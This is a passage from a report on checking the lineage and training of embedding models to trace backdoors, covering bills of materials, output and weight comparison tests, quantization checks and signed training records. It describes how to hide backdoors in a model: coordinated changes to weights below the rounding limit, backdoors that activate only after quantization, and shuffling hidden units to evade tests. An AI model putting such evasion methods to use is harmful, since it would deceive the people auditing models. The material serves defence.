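| Hash from a trusted source | yes | yes, if recorded before the hijacking | no | no |
| Pinned revision | only if the software also checks the files | yes, if pinned before the hijacking | no | no |
| Safetensors | no, blocks only code in the weights file | no | no | no |
| Malware scan | no, finds only known kinds of malware | no | no | no |
| Custom code turned off | no, blocks only the repository's code | no | no | no |
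| Verified organization | no | no | exposes impostors only | no |
| Signed commit | only if the user can check the key and the files | exposes a stolen token but not a stolen login | no | no |
| Model signature, publisher's separate identity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model signature, made by the hub at upload | yes | no | no | no |

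## Checks on a model's ancestry and training

A valid signature shows who released a model, but not which base encoder and text pairs went into it. If somebody found a backdoor in XLM-RoBERTa's files, every organization with an embedding model would want to know whether its model descends from them. It could look up what the publisher has declared, or run a test that doesn't rely on that declaration.

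### What a publisher can declare

On Hugging Face, the record of a model's ancestry starts with its model card, the description on its page. The card's header has a `base_model` field for the parent model's name. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that publishers can leave this field empty and that nobody verifies what they enter.

An AI bill of materials is a more complete record, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first made for ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets.

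Suppose someone publishes an 8-bit copy of the mid-sized E5. To trace a backdoor in it, a user would need roughly the entries below. The last column gives the closest match in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) list for AI bills of materials.

| Entry | For the E5 copy | Closest G7 element |
|---|---|---|
| Base encoder | BERT, with the exact revision and file hash | Model description (lineage) |
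| Mined text pairs | about 270 million, with sources, crawl date and a hash | Dataset provenance, dataset hash |
| Filter | the model that ranked the pairs, and the cut-off | Dataset provenance (processing steps) |
| Labelled data | the three datasets from the last round of training | Dataset name, dataset identifier |
| Training code | code revision, batch size, temperature, random seed | Model training properties |
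| Conversion | hash of the original E5 file, conversion tool and settings | SBOM dependency relationship |

A backdoored filter model could let poisoned pairs into the training data, so the ancestry record needs an entry for the filter, which is easy to forget. For a model built like Qwen3 Embedding, the record would also need entries for the language model that wrote its synthetic queries and for the checkpoints its team merged.

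All of this depends on the publisher's honesty. Someone who releases a backdoored retriever can list BERT as the base model and a clean dataset as the training data, and the record will look normal.

### How often the records are missing or wrong

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, according to an earlier study cited by Bin Adil and Aamir. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. Publishers had left more than half of the licence entries empty, and also more than half of the entries for the method used to produce the model from its parent, such as fine-tuning or quantization.

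Ajibode and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file. This roughly quadrupled the number of derivation chains they could trace, from 31,795 to 131,788. (The abstract calls this an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the share of the final chains that could not be traced before.) Such predictions could help fill in records that honest uploaders carelessly left incomplete. They are less useful against an attacker, who also writes the configuration file.

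The text of a model card often doesn't name the model's parent either. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the text of the cards for 2,055 derived models with known parents, looking for model names. The correct parent was among the names found for 54.3% of the models. The benchmark leaves out the cards' headers, so some of the other cards may have named the parent there.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator produces a CycloneDX record for each model and scores the record's completeness out of 100. These scores overstate how useful the records are. The average was 54.3, but even the emptiest record scored 46.6, because every model gets 20 points for basics such as the record's own serial number and format.

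Only 39.4% of the records named a dataset, and 0.22% had a meaningful description. None of the records, which covered nearly 98,000 models, had any information about training. This is probably due to the tool that generated the records as well as the publishers, since many model cards do describe training. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Text-generation models make up 84% of the sample, so the averages may not hold for embedding models.

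These studies measure missing records. Nobody appears to have measured how often a declared parent is false, although there are known cases of undeclared copying. Bin Adil and Aamir mention Llama3-V, a 2024 project that copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

### Testing for a parent by comparing outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one language model derives from another without seeing the weights of either. They give both models the same unfinished sentences and record the next token each one produces. For $T$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the match rate between a suspected parent $f$ and a suspected child $g$ is

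$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. No fixed match rate proves descent. Two sizes of GPT-2, neither of them derived from the other, agreed on 64% of prompts. The test therefore also compares the child with a set of control models that are clearly not its ancestors. It reports descent only if the suspected parent matches the child significantly better than every control does, after a correction for making many comparisons.

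For each control with match rate $\mu_c$, the significance comes from

$$z=\frac{\mu-\mu_c}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/T}}$$

where $p$ is the average of the two match rates. Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the child on 53% of prompts and the closest control agrees on 50%. With 1,000 prompts, $z$ is 1.34. Chance would produce a lead that large about 9% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so the test reports nothing. With 3,000 prompts, $z$ is 2.32, the probability falls to 1%, and the test reports descent if the other controls are further behind.

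More prompts therefore reveal weaker similarities, but two models can also be slightly similar because they learned from the same text. On the larger of two benchmarks, increasing the prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall (the share of real descendants that the test found) from 56% to 77%. Precision (the share of reported descendants that were real) fell from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, recall was 80–90% and precision was 90–95% across the two benchmarks. Precision was close to 100% when the tester already suspected a particular parent.

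The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, it fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included more specialized models. Nikolić and colleagues also assume the publisher isn't trying to evade the test.

A later rerun gave similar results. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), the test identified 146 of 160 real descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports false positive rates near zero for a related method on about 700 altered copies of five language models.

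None of these results covers embedding models, and the test would have to be changed to work on them, because they output a vector instead of a next token. A natural substitute would be to give both models the same queries and a fixed list of documents, and count how often they rank the same document first. The queries would have to be ambiguous, because any two good models would agree on a query with one obviously right answer, just as any two language models can finish a famous quotation the same way.

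### Testing for a shared origin by comparing weights

Someone who can download two models can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two models started training from separate random weights. If they didn't, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a common ancestor.

The test relies on a quirk of neural networks. Each layer computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models that started separately have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, whereas fine-tuning keeps the parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units have the same positions, using the rank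 correlation

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the difference in position for pair $i$. In a layer with four units, if units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 1, 2, 3 and 4, every difference is 0 and $r$ is 1. If they pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and $r$ is 0. A perfect match could easily be luck with four units, but practically can't be with thousands. The test converts each layer's correlation into a p-value and combines these p-values across layers.

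Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the design of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. The tester chooses the false alarm rate by setting the p-value threshold. At a threshold of 1%, about one unrelated pair in a hundred will look related.

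An attacker can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after training. Zhu and colleagues' second version withstands shuffling and works across different designs, but its p-values lack the first version's mathematical guarantee. Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling. Both also treat a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even though distillation may have copied a common-word backdoor from its teacher.

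The experiments don't include embedding models, but the method seems easier to transfer to them than the previous one, because it needs weights rather than next tokens. The second version worked on GPT-2, whose layers have the same general structure as BERT's.

The closest published test on encoders is discouraging. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026), which mostly studies image encoders, compared how encoders arrange the same inputs relative to one another. This comparison reliably traced 8-bit copies but ranked the correct parent first for only four of eight altered checkpoints.

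### What a match does and doesn't reveal about a backdoor

Derivation tests are most useful after somebody has found a backdoored base encoder. They could identify likely descendants among models with no declared parent. Their owners could then check whether the backdoor still works, since a match doesn't show that the backdoor survived contrastive training.

They are much less useful for judging an unfamiliar model. Suppose Lumen, the invented company that signed its own backdoored retriever, built it on E5 and said so. A derivation test would confirm the claim but wouldn't reveal the backdoor. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a method for rejecting false claims of ancestry. On the Llama 3 family, the method scored a true claim higher than a false one 97.7% of the time. It wouldn't help here either, because Lumen's claim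 is true.

These tests have to allow for ordinary fine-tuning, and a backdoor can change a model much less than fine-tuning does. To find a backdoor, a checker has to examine what changed between the parent model and its child.

### A copy described as only quantized

Quantization is the easiest case, because it should change the weights in a predictable way. Derivation tests recognize quantized copies well. Bin Adil and Aamir compared sampled weights from a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got a cosine similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *TokenPrint* that their fingerprint of a language model's outputs also stayed stable in 8-bit copies. But a cosine similarity of 0.998 still allows a difference about 6% as large as the weights themselves, which could be enough to contain a backdoor.

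A weight-by-weight comparison is stricter. Simple 8-bit quantization replaces each weight with a whole number from −127 to 127, and the software multiplies that number by a fixed step to restore an approximate weight. If the largest weight in a matrix is 0.5, the step $\Delta$ and the largest possible rounding error are

$$\Delta=\frac{0.5}{127}\approx 0.0039,\qquad |w'-w|\le\frac{\Delta}{2}\approx 0.002$$

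where $w$ is the original weight and $w'$ the restored one. Here are four weights from an imaginary copy:

| Original weight | Whole number in the copy | Restored weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | 127 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| 0.1234 | 31 | 0.1220 | 0.0014 |
| −0.0310 | −8 | −0.0315 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2000 | 54 | 0.2126 | 0.0126 |

The first three changes are within the limit, but the fourth is more than six times the limit. Rounding would have given 51, so something other than rounding changed that weight.

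The limit applies only to this kind of quantization. Many tools use a separate step for each row or block of weights, and some deliberately round certain weights away from the nearest whole number to reduce the model's overall error. The best check is therefore to quantize the original again with the same tool and settings and compare the whole numbers in the two quantized copies, which should all match. This check requires knowing the tool and settings, which is one reason to record the conversion in the bill of materials.

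If every weight in the copy matches the rounded original, the copy has no other changes, but it will still have any backdoor that the original had. A malicious publisher could also tune the original's weights so that the backdoor works only after rounding.

If the checker doesn't know the settings and can only confirm that no weight moved by more than 0.002, an attacker could still make coordinated changes within that limit. In a layer with 768 inputs, each either 1 or −1, ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel out and typically shift an output by about 0.03. If an attacker instead moves all 768 of that output's weights by 0.002 in the directions that suit a particular input, the shifts add up to about 1.5, nearly 50 times as much. The differences would then form a regular pattern rather than look like noise, so a checker should examine all of them together as well as the largest one.

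Fine-tuned copies are harder to check because honest training also changes weights throughout the model, with no natural limit on how much. An experiment from November 2026 suggests that these changes can still help reveal a backdoor. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. Some of the updates contained a backdoor that made the other model replace a web host with one chosen by the attacker. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. In all 40 cases, its first finding described the change correctly.

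The reader flagged only 1 of the 47 when the instructions described the swap as intended, so a publisher's explanation could easily mislead it. An embedding model would also need a different kind of summary, because its backdoor changes vectors and might not favour any particular word in an output. A correct `base_model` entry still has some security value, because a comparison like this requires the checker to know the parent and have a copy of it.

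### Signed training records

A publisher's description of how a model was trained is easier to believe if it is backed by a record made automatically during training. Erfan and colleagues describe several systems that produce such records. One of them, AIBoMGen, creates a signed bill of materials with hashes of the files and details of the computing environment. Atlas, Laminator and AICert add special hardware that can verify a computation even if the machine's owner isn't trustworthy.

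In outline, such a system hashes the base encoder, the training code and the dataset before training starts. It runs the training in an environment that the publisher can't secretly alter, then hashes the finished checkpoint and signs all the hashes together. The signed record ties the checkpoint to the encoder, code and data used to produce it, whereas an ordinary model signature covers only the finished files.

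With such a record, Lumen couldn't claim to have trained its retriever on a clean public dataset if it had used poisoned pairs, because the hashes wouldn't match. It would have to put the poisoned pairs into the recorded dataset or code. If Lumen published both, outsiders could search them. If it kept the dataset private, the hash would only show later whether Lumen had swapped that dataset for another.

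The record doesn't make the training data or base encoder safe, since poisoned web text and a backdoored encoder have valid hashes too. In those cases, it would mainly help after investigators identified the poisoned pages or the bad encoder, because they could then find every recorded model that used them.

### Retraining from published data and code

A user can also check a publisher's account of how a model was trained by retraining it from the published materials. Few publishers release enough for this, but *Nomic Embed* released the weights, the training code and the full curated data for nomic-embed-text-v1. A retrained model wouldn't have a backdoor that Nomic had added in an unpublished step, but it would probably learn one from poisoned pairs in the published data.

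Repeating the main training of the mid-sized E5 would cost roughly $1,500 in computing, at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour. A full reproduction of Nomic's model would also include training the base encoder, which Nomic made itself. Embedding models that start from a large language model would cost much more to reproduce, and hardly anyone could repeat the language model's pretraining.

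The bigger difficulty is that retrained weights almost certainly won't match the published ones, even if everybody is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in varying orders, and tiny differences grow over thousands of training steps. Comparing file hashes is therefore useless for this check.

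The independence test can't show whether two models were trained on the same data either. Zhu and colleagues trained two language models on the same data with the same method but different random starting weights, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated.

A tester can compare the models' search results. Two honest retrainings would show how much the rankings normally vary, and the published model should differ from them by about the same amount if it has no backdoor. The tester could also compare results separately for queries containing each common word. This should expose a trigger like "author", because the published model's rankings would differ from the others far more on queries containing that word than on the rest. A rare string used as a trigger would go undetected unless someone happened to test it.

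An organization that retrains a model to check the released weights could use the retrained model instead. Any tampering with the released weights would then not affect it, but poisoned data, malicious training code and a backdoored base encoder would remain possible. Nobody appears to have published a retraining of an embedding model as a security check.

### Official guidance and rules

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries issued it with the European Commission. The list covers the AI system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance, and the bill of materials itself. Embedding models fit easily, because the list treats each model in a system as a component and gives "encoder only", the design of BERT, as an example of an architecture.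 The elements are not mandatory, and the French agency ANSSI expects the list to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

On 29 July, the US agency CISA and partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). This general guidance covers all software and replaces a US list from 2021. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, it applies to AI and open-source software, and organizations that develop, buy or operate software should produce SBOMs and ask for them. The guidance is also a recommendation, but a buyer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

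Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note from June, contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel obligations under the European Union's AI Act, which are legally binding once they take effect. The Act's documentation duties fall mainly on the company that provides a high-risk system, such as software for ranking job applicants. That company must describe the pretrained components it used and, where relevant, where the training data came from. An embedding model inside such a system would be one of those components.

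The Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, but these probably don't apply to ordinary embedding models. The European Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate text, speech, images or video as a criterion, and an embedding model generates only vectors.

| Document | Whom it binds | Embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| G7 list for AI | nobody | covered as components of an AI system |
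| 2026 SBOM elements | nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires them | covered as software |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the system's provider, once the duties apply | covered as components of such a system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | the model's provider | probably not covered |

None of these documents requires people who upload small embedding models to a hub to declare the parent model. A company that has to document a high-risk system may therefore depend on a model card that the model's publisher filled in voluntarily. Under the G7 list, which allows for such gaps, a company documenting someone else's model should enter the hash as "unknown" if it can't access the model's files.
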